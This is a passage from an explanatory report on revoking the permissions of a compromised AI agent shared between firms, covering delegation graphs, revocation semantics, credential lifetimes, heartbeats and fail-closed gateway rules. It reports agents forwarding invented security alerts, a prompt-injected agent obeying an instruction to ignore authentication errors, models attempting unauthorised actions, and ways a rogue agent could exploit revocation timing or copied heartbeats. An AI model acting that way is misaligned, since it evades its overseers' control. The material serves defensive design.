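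| Distance at which cars could detect the bad transmitter | Exposure with voting | Exposure with a single accuser |
|---|---|---|
| 300 m | 2.9 s | 0.6 s |
| 200 m | 11.4 s | 4.1 s |
| 100 m | 25.8 s | 8.6 s |

The single-accuser method was faster than voting at every distance, but its mistakes did more damage. With a 5% chance of a false alarm per minute of contact, it led cars to ignore 12% of their honest neighbours. Voting tolerated twice that false-alarm rate if the false alarms were uncorrelated, which is hard to guarantee for agents that share a model. When attackers controlled a tenth of the cars and made false accusations freely, the single-accuser method led cars to ignore 21.2% of their honest neighbours. Scattered false votes had almost no effect, but a group of attackers large enough to reach the voting threshold could have expelled every honest car it met.

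The method doesn't transfer easily to companies. Clulow and Moore require honest devices to share a common interest, as one army's sensors do, but the retailer depends on A for its ordering and won't give it up for the carrier's benefit. Devices must also be of similar value, or an attacker can sacrifice an unimportant one to remove an important one, and new identities for AI agents can be created with almost no effort, as Microsoft's three auditors were.

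Money could replace the credential. The retailer might pay a deposit with each accusation and lose it if C turned out to be healthy. But with a 16% chance of being right, an honest accuser would lose the deposit 84% of the time and might well keep quiet. Charging only for cutoffs that the accuser imposes on others makes more sense. If the retailer had to compensate the carrier for being forced off a healthy C, it could expect to pay 0.84 × $6,000, or $5,040, a minute. The retailer would then insist on the cutoff only if the damage reaching it through B was worth that much.

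Moore and colleagues also proposed combining the two methods when time is short. One car acts immediately and accepts the penalty. If enough votes later confirm its accusation, the others let the accusing car transmit again. They didn't test the combination, but it suits a case like C's, where the retailer needs to act in minutes but the investigation may take hours.

### An outside authority orders it

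A regulator, a court or the operator of a marketplace can bind all the firms, including one that doesn't want to act. Such an authority has no stake in C's forecasts, but it has usually seen nothing firsthand. Moore and colleagues pointed out in 2007 that when one device accuses another and the second denies it, even a trusted central station can conclude only that one of the two is misbehaving.

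For high-risk AI systems, including those used in hiring or credit scoring, the EU's AI Act combines an outside authority with duties for firms. The European Commission's text of *Article 20* requires a provider, the company that puts such a system on the market or into service, to act immediately if it has reason to think the system breaches the Act. The provider must correct the system, withdraw it from supply, disable it or recall it from customers, as appropriate. It must also tell its distributors and any deployers, importers and authorised representative. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must immediately investigate the causes, together with the deployer if a deployer reported the problem, and inform the national market surveillance authorities and any body that certified the system.

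Under *Article 26* in the Commission's text, deployers who have reason to think that using the system as instructed may create such a risk must suspend it and tell the authority and the provider or distributor without undue delay. They need not wait for the provider to agree. Under *Article 79* of the same text, the authority can require the operator to correct, withdraw or recall the system, and can restrict or prohibit it if the operator does too little.

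Most of this isn't yet in force. In July 2026, an amendment postponed the part of the Act that contains the duties in Articles 20 and 26, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as toys, the date is 2 August 2028. The authorities' procedure in *Article 79* has applied since 2 August 2026, though it will probably matter more for high-risk systems once those duties apply.

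These rules most likely wouldn't apply to C, because forecasting a retailer's stock isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Even if C did something on the list, such as screening job applicants, the retailer and the carrier might not be told of a fault. Article 20 requires the provider to tell deployers, but firms that only receive results from an agent the forecasting firm runs itself may not count as deployers. They would need a right to notice in their contracts.

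### What to agree in advance

The contracts should first settle who may revoke what. Each firm should be free to withdraw its own delegation at any time without asking the others, and only C's owner should be able to disable C for everyone. The firms could require that, before a cutoff binds both customers, either both consent or one agrees to cover the other's losses if C proves healthy. Gateways then need to check that whoever signed a revocation had the right to make it.

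An accusation should name the agent or person who saw the problem first-hand, give a suspected start time, and include the signed messages or logs. The firms should agree not to treat repetition of an accusation as further evidence. For a shared cutoff, they can also require confirmation from an independent source or from C's owner.

The carrier should have to respond to the retailer's warning, even though it doesn't have to follow the retailer's judgement. The contract might give it one minute to acknowledge a warning and five for a named member of staff to choose between a hold, a cutoff and carrying on. That person should confirm serious warnings over a channel the agents can't write to, such as a telephone number in the contract. In Microsoft's tests, agents forwarded invented security alerts to their human owners.

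C's owner needs a way to appeal, since an attacker may have arranged the whole accusation. The owner should receive the evidence promptly, unless disclosure would help an intruder, and be able to answer with a fresh attestation or test results. Someone who took no part in the original decision should hear the appeal. Raya and colleagues made local expulsion temporary and left the final decision to the issuer. A time limit would help the retailer too. If the retailer's hold on C lapses after, say, two hours unless someone renews it with new evidence, a false accusation can't keep C out just because nobody has reviewed it.

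## Choosing exactly which permissions to withdraw

When the retailer withdraws its delegation to C, who loses permission depends on what other firms have delegated. To work that out, the firms need a map of who granted what to whom.

### Delegations as a graph

A delegation graph consists of agents and the arrows, or edges, that run from grantor to agent. The arrows start from roots, parties whose authority nobody had to grant, such as the owner of a database.

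Each permission needs its own graph, because an agent may have several grantors for one permission and a single grantor for another. The revocation specification for UCAN, a format for permission tokens that holders can pass on, gives an example with three permissions, X, Y and Z. Bob gives Y and Z to Dan, and X and Y to Carol. Carol passes X and Y to Dan, who then passes all three permissions to Erin. If Bob revokes Carol's grant to Dan, Erin loses X but keeps Y and Z, because Dan still has those from Bob.

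In the invented case, suppose the retailer and the carrier share a warehouse. Its gateway lets A and B book loading bays and pass that permission on, so A and B are the roots. Both delegate to C, and C delegates to D:

A → C, B → C, C → D

Suppose also that an agent may book a bay as long as one unbroken chain of delegations leads to it from a root. Write G for the graph and reach(G) for all the agents that such chains lead to. In *VERA*, Liu and colleagues define the agents that should lose permission when somebody removes an edge e:

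T(e) = reach(G) ∖ reach(G ∖ {e})

The sign ∖ means "leaving out", so T(e) contains the agents that have permission with e in place but not without it. These are exactly the agents whose every chain from a root uses e. If any of an agent's chains avoids e, that chain survives the removal of e and the agent keeps its permission. If all of its chains use e, the removal breaks them all and the agent loses the permission it had.

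Software can find T(e) by starting at the roots, following the arrows and marking every agent it reaches. It then repeats this without e and compares the two sets of marks. Each pass visits each agent and each arrow at most once, so the time grows in proportion to the size of the graph. With 2,000 agents, Liu and colleagues' program took about 2 milliseconds.

| Edges removed | Agents that lose permission to book bays |
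|---|---|
| A → C | None, because B still authorises C |
| B → C | None, because A still authorises C |
| C → D | D |
| A → C and B → C | C and D |

Databases follow the same rule. The *REVOKE* page in the manual for PostgreSQL, a widely used database, describes two users, A and B, who have granted the same privilege to C. A can revoke only its own grant, so C keeps the privilege. A user can also make a revocation cascade to everyone further down the chain, but those users may keep the privilege if they also hold it through somebody else.

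For other permissions, the retailer's withdrawal has an immediate effect. Only the retailer can let anyone read its sales records, so removing A → C from the graph for that permission cuts off C and D.

Some edges are valid only some of the time. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) treats a delegation as a contract with conditions, such as "valid only on secure hardware", that the system checks at each use. If the carrier's delegation to C covered only the daytime, removing A → C would disable nothing at 09:45 but would disable C and D that night.

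### Two withdrawals at the same moment

At 09:45, the retailer and the carrier both withdraw their delegations. Suppose each firm's software checks a graph that doesn't yet show the other's withdrawal. The retailer's software finds that B still authorises C, so it disables nobody. The carrier's software finds that A still authorises C, so it also disables nobody. Each result would be correct if only one firm had withdrawn, but together they leave C and D booking loading bays without authority from either firm.

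The firms can't get the right answer by adding up the results for single edges. They have to remove the whole set of edges, R, and then compare:

T(R) = reach(G) ∖ reach(G ∖ R)

They can also process the withdrawals one at a time, as long as each calculation starts from the graph left by the previous one. Once A → C is gone, removing B → C disables C and D.

To measure how often adding up single results fails, Liu and colleagues generated 200 random graphs of 80 agents each and sampled 39,991 sets of two to four edges leading into agents with more than one grantor. In about 21% of these sets, adding up the single results missed at least one agent that should have lost permission, and in the worst case it missed five. They chose edges where the mistake was likely, so the 21% figure doesn't apply to revocations in general. But several firms are especially likely to revoke the same agent at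 once during a security incident, when a missed agent could do the most harm.

### Ending a contract or distrusting a peer

Removing A → C is the right step if the retailer's contract with the forecasting firm has ended. The carrier still wants C's help and nobody thinks C is dangerous, so C should keep booking bays for the carrier.

If the retailer suspects that an attacker controls C, removing A → C isn't enough, because the attacker can still reach the same loading bays through the carrier's delegation. Every permission C holds needs to be withdrawn, whoever granted it, which means removing every arrow into C in each permission's graph. The retailer can tell its own gateways to refuse C whatever permission C presents, but for the shared warehouse it needs the carrier to agree or C's owner to act.

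The reason for revoking an agent's permission also affects whether agents further down the chain should keep theirs. In *Postulates for Revocation Schemes*, Cramer and Casini compare an employee who moves to another job with one who has abused their rights. The permissions that the first employee granted to colleagues should stay in place, but it makes sense to delete those that the abuser granted. Likewise, if the forecasting firm retires C for routine reasons, D should probably keep its permission, and somebody with authority has to grant it to D directly. If C is compromised, the attacker may have granted D's permission.

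An attacker who steals the forecasting firm's signing key can issue delegations in the firm's name. The firm's customers then have reason to distrust everything signed with that key, including delegations from agents that work correctly.

### Eight kinds of revocation

Computer scientists sorted out many of these choices before AI agents existed. Hagström, Jajodia and colleagues (2001), in *Revocations*, classified the methods that database systems used by three properties, each with two options. Applied to a revocation of C's permission, they are:

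| Property | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Propagation | Local: the agents that C authorised keep their permission | Global: they lose it too, unless they hold it some other way |
| Dominance | Weak: permissions from C's other grantors stand | Strong: the revocation overrides other grantors who depend on the revoker |
| Resilience | Delete: somebody can grant C the permission again | Negative: a standing block cancels any new grant as well |

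The options combine into eight kinds of revocation. Removing a single edge is a weak, global deletion. A firm that doubts C's integrity wants a global, lasting revocation that overrides C's other grantors. But a strong revocation in the 2001 scheme overrides only grantors whose authority depends on the revoker. The carrier's authority doesn't come from the retailer, so the retailer couldn't override it. Cramer and an earlier group of co-authors added a more powerful option that overrides every grantor. The firms could reserve this option for C's owner.

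Cramer and Casini also found that the result of a revocation could depend on small differences in timing. Suppose the retailer has delegated directly to both C and D. C is about to delegate to D as well, and the retailer is about to make a strong, global deletion of C's permission. If the retailer acts first, D keeps the permission it got from the retailer, but if C acts first, D loses that permission too. Agents can delegate within a fraction of a second, so the order may be a matter of chance. An attacker who expected C to lose its permission could exploit this flaw by quickly delegating from C to healthy agents, so that they lose their permissions too.

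A rogue agent with the right to make strong revocations could also delete D's permission, and taking that right away from the rogue wouldn't bring the permission back. Cramer and Casini therefore use a block that stops working when its issuer loses the right to impose it. After a false accusation, the victim's permission would return when the firms discovered who was lying.

Blocks make it much harder to decide who has permission. Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues showed in *Resilient Delegation Revocation with Precedence for Predecessors is NP-Complete* that two published definitions could give an agent access even when every chain leading to it contained someone who had blocked it. They proved that under a safe definition, deciding whether an agent has access is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large graph. Limiting the length of delegation chains or arranging the agents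 in a tree makes the problem manageable again. For a handful of companies, it is simpler for each gateway to keep a list of agents it will never accept and check that list before the graph.

### Four ways to aim a revocation

Most existing revocation tools can't target a single delegation. They cancel a credential, a whole branch of the graph, or whatever one company has on record. An over-revocation cuts off agents that should have kept their authority, and an under-revocation misses agents that should have lost it. If M is the set of agents a method cuts off and S is the set it should cut off, the over-revoked agents are M ∖ S and the under-revoked agents are S ∖ M.

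The table shows four methods applied to the shared warehouse. The retailer's and the carrier's records are assumed to list C but not D, because C itself delegated to D.

| Method | A → C ends; nobody should lose permission | A → C and B → C end; C and D should lose permission |
|---|---|---|
| Edge: remove the named delegations and recalculate | Cuts off nobody | Cuts off C and D |
| Subtree: cut off C and every agent below it | Wrongly cuts off C and D | Cuts off C and D |
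| Credential: cancel everything C holds | Wrongly cuts off C | Cuts off C, but misses D if the gateway checks only D's own credential |
| Single company: follow delegations only as far as one firm's records go | Wrongly cuts off C | Cuts off C, but misses D |

Whether these results are errors depends on the purpose of the revocation. If the retailer ends A → C because it believes C is compromised, C and D should both lose permission. The subtree method is then correct, while edge revocation wrongly lets both agents keep their permission.

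To compare the methods on working agents, Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each in LangGraph, a framework for building systems of agents. This gave them 500 records of agents calling one another. They then replayed 1,960 withdrawals, each of a single delegation, assuming that any one chain is enough. Edge revocation was exactly right in every case, subtree revocation in 35.7% of cases, and single-company revocation in 49.0%.

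In 320 of the withdrawals, the agent losing a delegation had another valid grantor, and subtree revocation wrongly cut it off in all 320. In 880 withdrawals, some of the agents that should have lost authority were across a company boundary, and single-company revocation missed agents in all 880.

Those two results follow from how the methods work. Subtree revocation always cuts off the agent at the end of the arrow, so it was bound to fail whenever that agent had another grantor. The informative result is that 13 of the 25 combinations included an agent with more than one grantor, and eight included an agent shared between companies. But the researchers designed these workflows themselves, so the counts don't show how often real firms share agents. The 20 repetitions don't add evidence on this point either, because each one uses the same workflow and input.

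Liu and colleagues also extracted 47 graphs from the code of 28 LangGraph applications that other developers had written. In 31 of them, at least one agent could receive work from more than one other agent. They could apply their method directly to only 18 graphs, because the other 29 contained loops, in which work can return to an agent that has already handled it. VERA deals with loops by treating each round of work as a new event. In the 18 graphs without loops, subtree revocation gave the wrong answer for about 55% of the edges. These graphs were small, averaging about seven agents each. They show how developers arranged their programs, which isn't always the same as who granted permission to whom.

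The study does not cover how revocations are delivered, and they can arrive late or not at all. Firms would also have to add edge revocation to their current protocols. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) notes that the standards for MCP and A2A cover authentication and broad scopes, while research systems tie authority to specific operations. VERA's designers propose an adapter that records and signs each delegation, so developers can keep their existing frameworks.

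### Checking the answer from signed evidence

The warehouse's gateway may receive a message that C and D have lost permission to book bays. It shouldn't simply believe the message, because a false one would stop the carrier's deliveries. Liu and colleagues describe how a relying party can check such a claim without asking a central authority. The sender provides a list of agents that have lost permission and a list of those that have kept it, together with signed evidence. The gateway then makes four checks:

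1. Every delegation and revocation in the evidence carries a valid signature from the company entitled to make it. The gateway obtained the companies' public keys beforehand.
2. Each agent on the "kept" list has a chain of signed delegations from a root, none of them revoked.
3. Each agent on the "lost" list comes with a complete list, signed by its own deployer, of the delegations it has accepted. Any of these that nobody has revoked must come from another agent on the "lost" list.
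4. No agent is on both lists, and together they match a signed roster of every agent that had permission before.

If C still had a working chain, that chain would have to enter the "lost" group from outside at some point, which the third check rules out. Suppose the retailer has withdrawn its delegation and wants to force C out for everyone, so it leaves B → C out of the evidence. C's signed list includes the carrier's delegation, so the gateway detects the omission. Liu and colleagues forged 40 such claims, and their program rejected all of them. The fourth check stops a sender from leaving D out of both lists.

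With 2,000 agents, verifying the evidence took a little under half a second, nearly all of it spent checking signatures. A gateway only has to do this when a revocation arrives, and can then use the stored result for each request. But the evidence was about two thirds the size of the full signed graph, so a supplier that received it could learn a good deal about who else used the forecasting firm.

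The method assumes that a company won't sign a list that contradicts the delegations its agents have accepted. That assumption is weakest for the forecasting firm, since an attacker who has taken over C may also have gained access to the key that signs C's list. The result is also correct only for the revocations the gateway has received. If the retailer's notice has arrived but the carrier's hasn't, all four checks can pass while C remains on the "kept" list.

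### When one grantor isn't enough

The warehouse might require both firms to approve any outside agent. Removing A → C would then disable C and D, even though B → C remained. The formula for T(e) would give the wrong answer, because it keeps any agent with at least one chain left.

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) handles both kinds of rule by recording, for each piece of work, every minimal set of roots that would authorise it. The work can keep its authority only if at least one of those sets is still complete. In the table, S is a supplier that can also approve agents.

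| Rule for authorising C | Smallest sufficient sets | After A withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of A and B | {A}, {B} | B is enough, so C can continue |
| Both A and B | {A, B} | No complete set remains, so C and D lose permission |
| Any two of A, B and S | {A, B}, {A, S}, {B, S} | B and S are enough, so C can continue |

A simpler record would list A and B as C's grantors without showing whether C needs one or both. Cutting C off when either withdraws would wrongly revoke its permission if one grantor is enough, while keeping C as long as either remains would wrongly preserve its permission if both are required. Even when the remaining grantors are enough to authorize C, work it started under the retailer's authority has to move explicitly to the carrier's before it can continue.

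Listing roots also exposes approvals that only appear to be independent. Suppose the warehouse requires two approvals and the retailer provides both, one from A and one from another of its agents. C then has two grantors, but both get their authority from the same firm. These approvals would satisfy a rule that counts grantors, but not one that requires two roots if the retailer itself were the root.

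### Why a list of current permissions isn't enough

Suppose the warehouse keeps only a list of the agents that may book bays, and D is on it. The firms now cut off C. D should lose its permission if C was its only grantor, but keep it if A had also delegated to D directly. The list is the same in both cases, so no one can tell from it whether to remove D.

*ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) proves that a complete record of which agents can currently pass permission to which others, directly or through a chain, isn't enough either. Suppose a root and ten agents form a line in which each delegates to the next. Any of them could also have delegated directly to an agent further along. There are 45 possible shortcuts like this, and none of them changes the record. But after later revocations, each shortcut can determine whether an agent keeps its permission. About 35 trillion (2⁴⁵)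 different histories therefore produce the same record now but require different decisions later.

Telling those histories apart takes only 45 bits of memory, one for each shortcut. For N agents and one permission, a system that never revokes anything needs about N bits, and one that allows revocation may need about N². With 1,000 agents, N² is a million bits, or 125 kilobytes. A firm can easily store this much, but it needs to keep the delegations themselves and not just a summary of their current effect.

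If each agent could have only one grantor per permission, the memory would shrink to roughly 10,000 bits and subtree revocation would be exact. Zhu and Wang's *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) uses a single-parent structure for successive versions of agents that rewrite their own code. Revoking one version disables all its descendants, except any that have since received authority from an independent source. With the retailer and the carrier, though, C would lose access to the warehouse whenever the firm that granted it withdrew, even if the other firm still wanted C's help.

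The firms also need to decide what happens to C's old delegation to D if they later restore C's permission. Choi and colleagues describe two rules. Under one, the system keeps C → D on record while C is cut off, and D regains its permission as soon as C does. Under the other, the system deletes C → D when C loses its permission, and C has to grant it again. Deletion is safer after a compromise, because an attacker may have used C to create delegations that nobody has noticed.

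A language model can't reliably replace these records. Choi and colleagues built pairs of cases with the same current permissions and the same later revocation, but opposite correct answers. GPT-5.6, a model from OpenAI, got both answers right in 30 of 32 pairs when it could read the full history. With a summary of at most 256 tokens (a token is a short piece of text), it got none of the pairs right, because the two summaries in each pair were identical.

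In another test, models had to keep their own notes as delegations and revocations arrived. Qwen3.6 got 57 of 96 pairs right from its notes, compared with 94 when the researchers gave it an exact record. Gemma 4 got 61 right from its notes and 88 from the exact record. The exact record would always have fit in the space allowed for notes, so the models lost information they had room to keep. Gemma sometimes kept a delegation in its notes but dropped the one it depended on.

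A gateway with an exact record can stop a model's mistakes from taking effect. The researchers ran Qwen3.6 on 128 cases with a gateway that only advised and on 128 with one that could refuse requests. The model attempted eight unauthorised actions in each set, and all of them went through except when the gateway could refuse. The retailer should keep its delegation records in a database that its gateways consult and A can't change, rather than rely on A's memory of who has lost permission.

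## Making the revocation take effect everywhere

Once the firms know which permissions to withdraw, every gateway that might accept them has to stop doing so. In the invented case this takes eight minutes, from 09:45 to 09:53. The delay depends mostly on how gateways detect that a credential is no longer valid. Some methods notify the gateways directly. Others make the credential expire unless somebody keeps renewing it, so a gateway that receives no message eventually refuses it.

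| Method | Longest delay | Load | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published list | Time between publications plus time between downloads | One download per gateway per interval | A gateway keeps using an old list |
| Online status check | Almost none, unless the gateway stores answers | One query per request | The status service is down |
| Pushed event | Delivery time | One message per receiver per revocation | The message gets lost, or nobody applies it |
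| Short-lived credential | Delivery time to the issuer plus one lifetime | One renewal per lifetime | An outage at the issuer stops healthy agents |
| Heartbeat | About 40 seconds at typical settings | One short message per agent every ten seconds | Lost heartbeats stop healthy agents |

### Lists and status checks

A revocation list is a signed file of cancelled credentials that the issuer publishes and gateways download. If the issuer publishes every five minutes and a gateway downloads every five minutes, a revocation can take ten minutes to arrive, and C supports 60 decisions in that time. Shorter intervals increase traffic, because each gateway fetches the list even when nothing has changed.

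A gateway that can't fetch the new list still has the old one, which shows C as valid. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a design for infrastructure that connects agents, therefore recommends that every status result include its source, when it was observed and how fresh it is. At 09:50, the retailer's gateway could then tell that C was valid at 09:30, but not whether C had been revoked since.

With an online check, the gateway queries the issuer about C at each request. This is the quickest way to learn of a revocation, but it adds a round trip to every request and reveals everything C does to the issuer. Storing the answer avoids repeated round trips but brings back the delay in learning of a revocation. If a gateway checks C every three minutes, a revocation can go unnoticed for up to three minutes plus the time the issuer takes to record it.

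Web browsers have tried both methods on the certificates that prove a website's identity. Full revocation lists grew too large for browsers to download, so many switched to the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), which lets them ask about one certificate at a time. But the queries revealed which sites people visited. When no answer came, browsers usually accepted the certificate anyway, because refusing would have made much of the web depend on the status servers. An attacker able to impersonate a site could often block the query too, and the browser would then usually accept the revoked certificate.

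Browsers have since moved away from asking certificate authorities whether a certificate has been revoked. Let's Encrypt, the largest certificate authority, shut down its OCSP service in August 2025. As of 2026, Chrome relies mainly on a short list of important revocations that Google selects and distributes, while desktop Firefox downloads a compressed file that covers nearly all revocations. The industry is also shortening certificate lifetimes. Rules agreed in 2025 limit new certificates to 200 days from March 2026 and to 47 days from March 2029, and Let's Encrypt offers some that last about six days. Even six days is far too long for agents, because at six decisions a minute, C would support 51,840 decisions in that time.

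### Pushed security events

The issuer can instead send a message as soon as it revokes something. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used log-in standards, has two specifications for this. The Shared Signals Framework defines how a transmitter sends signed security events to a receiver. The receiver can have events pushed to it or poll for them. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines the events, such as the end of a user's session.

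Pushing is fast and causes little traffic, because the transmitter sends nothing until there is a revocation. Its weak point is failure after delivery. Liu and colleagues found that pushing and polling could each get a gateway to refuse C, but polling couldn't repair a push that failed after the receiver had acknowledged the event, because the transmitter then counted the event as delivered and stopped holding it for collection. The retailer would need a separate log that gateways can read, or a transmitter that keeps the event until the gateways themselves confirm it. The event should also carry signed evidence of which agents lose permission, as in Liu and colleagues' VERA design.

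*Agent Authenticator* (2026) applies Shared Signals to the agent's keys. Software that holds the keys in secure hardware listens for events from the company's identity provider, the server that confirms the identity of its users and agents. When the provider reports a revocation, the software destroys the keys. The agent's access tokens work only with its keys, so destroying the keys also disables tokens the agent already has, even at a gateway that hasn't received the revocation. But the event has to reach the machine that holds the keys, which in C's case belongs to the forecasting firm.

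### Short-lived credentials and the exposure bound

If credentials expire quickly, the issuer can revoke C simply by not renewing it. Suppose the news of the withdrawal takes a time δ to reach the server that issues C's credentials. Just before it arrives, the server may issue one last credential, with a lifetime TTL (time to live). Gateways that check only the expiry date will then accept C until δ + TTL after the withdrawal. If C makes v decisions a minute, the number it can make in that time is at most

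v(TTL + δ).

In the invented case, credentials last five minutes and the news takes three minutes to arrive. The last renewal can come as late as 09:48 and expire at 09:53, so the bound is 6 × (5 + 3) = 48 decisions. If renewals fall at random times, the last credential is on average halfway through its life when the news arrives, and the average is about 33 decisions.

Shortening the lifetime by four fifths, to one minute, reduces the exposure bound only by half, to 6 × (1 + 3) = 24, because the delivery delay hasn't changed.

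| Lifetime | Delivery delay | Most decisions after withdrawal | Renewals per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 3 minutes | 48 | 12 |
| 1 minute | 3 minutes | 24 | 60 |
| 5 minutes | 10 seconds | 31 | 12 |
| 1 minute | 10 seconds | 7 | 60 |

Shorter lifetimes require more renewals and leave less time to survive an outage. If the issuer goes down for two minutes, C's credential has a 40% chance of expiring during the outage if it lasts five minutes, and is certain to expire if it lasts one minute.

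The retailer estimated earlier that a compromised C costs it $9,000 a minute and that doing without a healthy one costs $1,000 a minute. Cutting the lifetime from five minutes to one shortens the average exposure by two minutes, which saves $18,000 each time the retailer revokes a C that really is compromised. It also adds an average of two minutes without forecasts to every outage of five minutes or more, which costs $2,000. The shorter lifetime is therefore worthwhile unless such outages are more than nine times as common as real compromises. They may well be, and in that case the retailer does better to shorten the delivery delay, because that doesn't make C more vulnerable to outages.

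Expiry doesn't stop everything a credential has started. Zhu and Wang point out that a token may already have created another token or started a long-running job, and that work a system accepted before the revocation has to be stopped separately.

### Limiting the number of operations

The bound also assumes that C keeps working at the same speed. An attacker who takes over C might raise its rate from six decisions a minute to 600, and then the eight minutes would allow 4,800 decisions. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) recommends credentials that run out after n operations instead of after a fixed time. After n operations, C has to ask the issuer for more, and the issuer refuses if it has revoked C. C can therefore perform at most n operations after the issuer records the revocation, however fast it works.

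Parakhin compared the methods in a simulation of a sales agent that performs 100 operations per time step.

| Method | Setting | Operations after revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Time-limited credential | 60 steps | 6,000 |
| Periodic status check | Every 23 steps | 2,400 |
| Pushed revocation | 5 steps to deliver | 500 |
| Operation-limited credential | 50 operations | 50 |

The agent's speed and the delays were fixed, so these results only confirm the arithmetic. The advantage also depends on the agent being fast. In a second scenario with slower payment agents, a limit of 60 operations let through 32.3 on average, slightly more than the 29.9 under a time limit. The order of the other methods also changed. When a monitor triggered the revocation automatically, periodic checks let through 10.8 operations and pushing let through 108, because the simulated agents kept working while the pushed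 message travelled.

C's speed stops mattering only once the revocation reaches the issuer. Until then, the issuer keeps giving C new allowances, so the full bound is vδ + n. With n = 10 and a three-minute delay, that comes to 28 decisions at C's normal speed and 1,810 at 600 a minute. The gateways also need to share one counter, or C could use the whole allowance at each of them. Small allowances add delay, since with n = 10 every tenth operation requires a request to the issuer. Limiting the number of operations also doesn't limit their size, and Parakhin notes that an attacker could choose the most damaging ones.

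### Heartbeats

A heartbeat is a message that a system sends at regular intervals to show that it is still running. Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, uses it to keep credentials valid. Every ten seconds, a parent agent signs a short statement that contains the number of the current ten-second period. Its child attaches the latest heartbeat to each request and signs the two together with a random number from the gateway, which prevents anyone from reusing an old request. The gateway then checks four things:

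1. By its own clock, the heartbeat is no more than three periods old.
2. The parent's signature on the heartbeat is valid.
3. The child's credential belongs to that parent.
4. The child's own signature is valid.

The gateway needs only a clock and the parent's public key, which it obtained beforehand. If the parent stops, its children lose access within 40 seconds, without anyone having to receive a revocation message. That limit is the 30 seconds a heartbeat stays fresh plus one ten-second period.

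Suppose the retailer acts as C's parent and stops sending heartbeats at 09:45. There is no issuer to inform, so δ is zero, and C can support at most four more decisions instead of 48. To also stop D, the gateway has to check the whole chain from the retailer through C to D, because a compromised C could keep producing heartbeats for D. Deochake tested a hierarchy of 49 agents on four levels, with settings that allowed up to 20 seconds for access to end. After he stopped the agent at the top, the other 48 all lost access within 16 seconds.

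Another test used five working agents running on GPT-4o-mini. With ordinary hour-long tokens, they made 175 tool calls in the 45 seconds after their parent stopped and could have continued for almost an hour. With heartbeats, they made 48 calls in 12 seconds and none afterwards. Deochake reports a 90-fold improvement, but that compares 40 seconds with an hour. Compared with five-minute credentials, the improvement is 7.5-fold. In a further test, an injected instruction told an agent to ignore authentication errors and carry on. The agent obeyed, but the gateway refused all ten of its attempts.

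The drawback is that lost heartbeats look like a revocation. When 10% of heartbeats went missing at random in Deochake's simulation, gateways refused 0.15% of valid requests. At 30%, they refused 1.24%. Real outages are more disruptive because heartbeats are lost together, and a healthy group of agents stops after 40 seconds without any. Passing heartbeats from agent to agent can help or hurt, depending on how many others each agent forwards them to. When each forwarded them to three others, about 11% of agents were in parts of the network that no heartbeat reached. When each forwarded them to five, heartbeats reached every agent.

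*A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents on MPI and Batch-Scheduled HPC* (2026) shows that a system can stop processes quickly when a shared signal ends, but can also stop them by mistake. In its test, a simulation ran as 16 processes that all depended on heartbeats signed by one hardware device. Unplugging the device made the system kill all 16, the first after 0.29 seconds. The system had also once halted all 16 while the device was working properly, because they had all contacted it at once and its replies got lost.

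Heartbeats have gaps that a firm could easily miss. A gateway whose clock runs 30 seconds slow may accept a child for 70 seconds. An attacker who steals the parent's signing key can produce heartbeats indefinitely, and the only remedy is to tell every gateway to stop trusting the key. Deochake also suggests cutting off a single child by stopping its heartbeats. But in the published protocol a parent sends the same heartbeat to all its children, so a compromised child could copy one from a sibling and pass all four checks. The retailer would need to make each heartbeat specific to one agent, or also put C on a list of agents to refuse.

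### Combining methods

Liu and colleagues modelled ten ways of spreading a revocation to 1,000 gateways, including versions of all the methods above except operation limits. They assumed that a fifth of the gateways couldn't receive the revocation by the normal route, and set limits on accepted calls, refused valid calls, traffic and missing audit records. Two approaches stayed within every limit. In one, gateways read a signed log every ten seconds. The other pushed the revocation to gateways and let them recover anything they missed from one another and from a log.

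The repaired push let through 0.9 calls per gateway after the revocation, compared with 50.5 for the log alone, and used 8.0 messages per gateway instead of 6.0. When half the gateways were cut off from the normal route, it let through only 1.7 calls but needed 9.5 messages, more than the limit of 8.1 the researchers had set. A firm that can handle one or two more messages per gateway might reasonably disregard that limit.

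Checking the status at every request took 600 messages per gateway. Heartbeats failed partly because the test required a record of the revocation, and they don't leave one. The retailer needs that record if it later has to show the carrier what it did at 09:45, but the lack of one doesn't make heartbeats any slower at stopping C. A firm could combine heartbeats with a pushed event. The event would usually stop C within seconds and leave a record, and the missing heartbeat would stop C if the event got lost.

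### When a gateway cannot learn C's status

Eventually a gateway will receive a request from C and be unable to check whether C's permission still stands. It can refuse the request, which engineers call failing closed, or accept it, which they call failing open. Failing closed means that a network fault causes lost work. In the ten-way model, gateways that failed closed refused 20% of valid calls. Failing open gives an attacker a reason to cause the fault, as with the browsers' status checks.

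Deochake argues for failing closed where a rogue agent could do irreversible harm. *OpenAgenet* draws the line between new and old: a node whose authorisation has been suspended or revoked may not perform new restricted actions, while material it has already supplied may stay available, depending on the risk. Zhu and Wang add the option of holding an action until current evidence arrives. The retailer could set its rule by type of action:

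| What C asks to do | If C's status is unknown | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read a public delivery timetable | Accept | A mistake costs nothing |
| Place an order that the retailer can cancel | Hold for a few minutes, then ask staff | Delay is cheap and so is cancelling |
| Read confidential sales records | Refuse | Nobody can undo a disclosure |
| Pay a supplier or delete records | Refuse | The retailer may be unable to reverse it |
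| Delegate to another agent | Refuse | A new agent would then have to be found and revoked too |

As a compromise, the gateway can keep accepting C for a grace period g after it last confirmed C's status, which raises the exposure bound to v(TTL + δ + g). A two-minute grace period would add 12 decisions to the 48.

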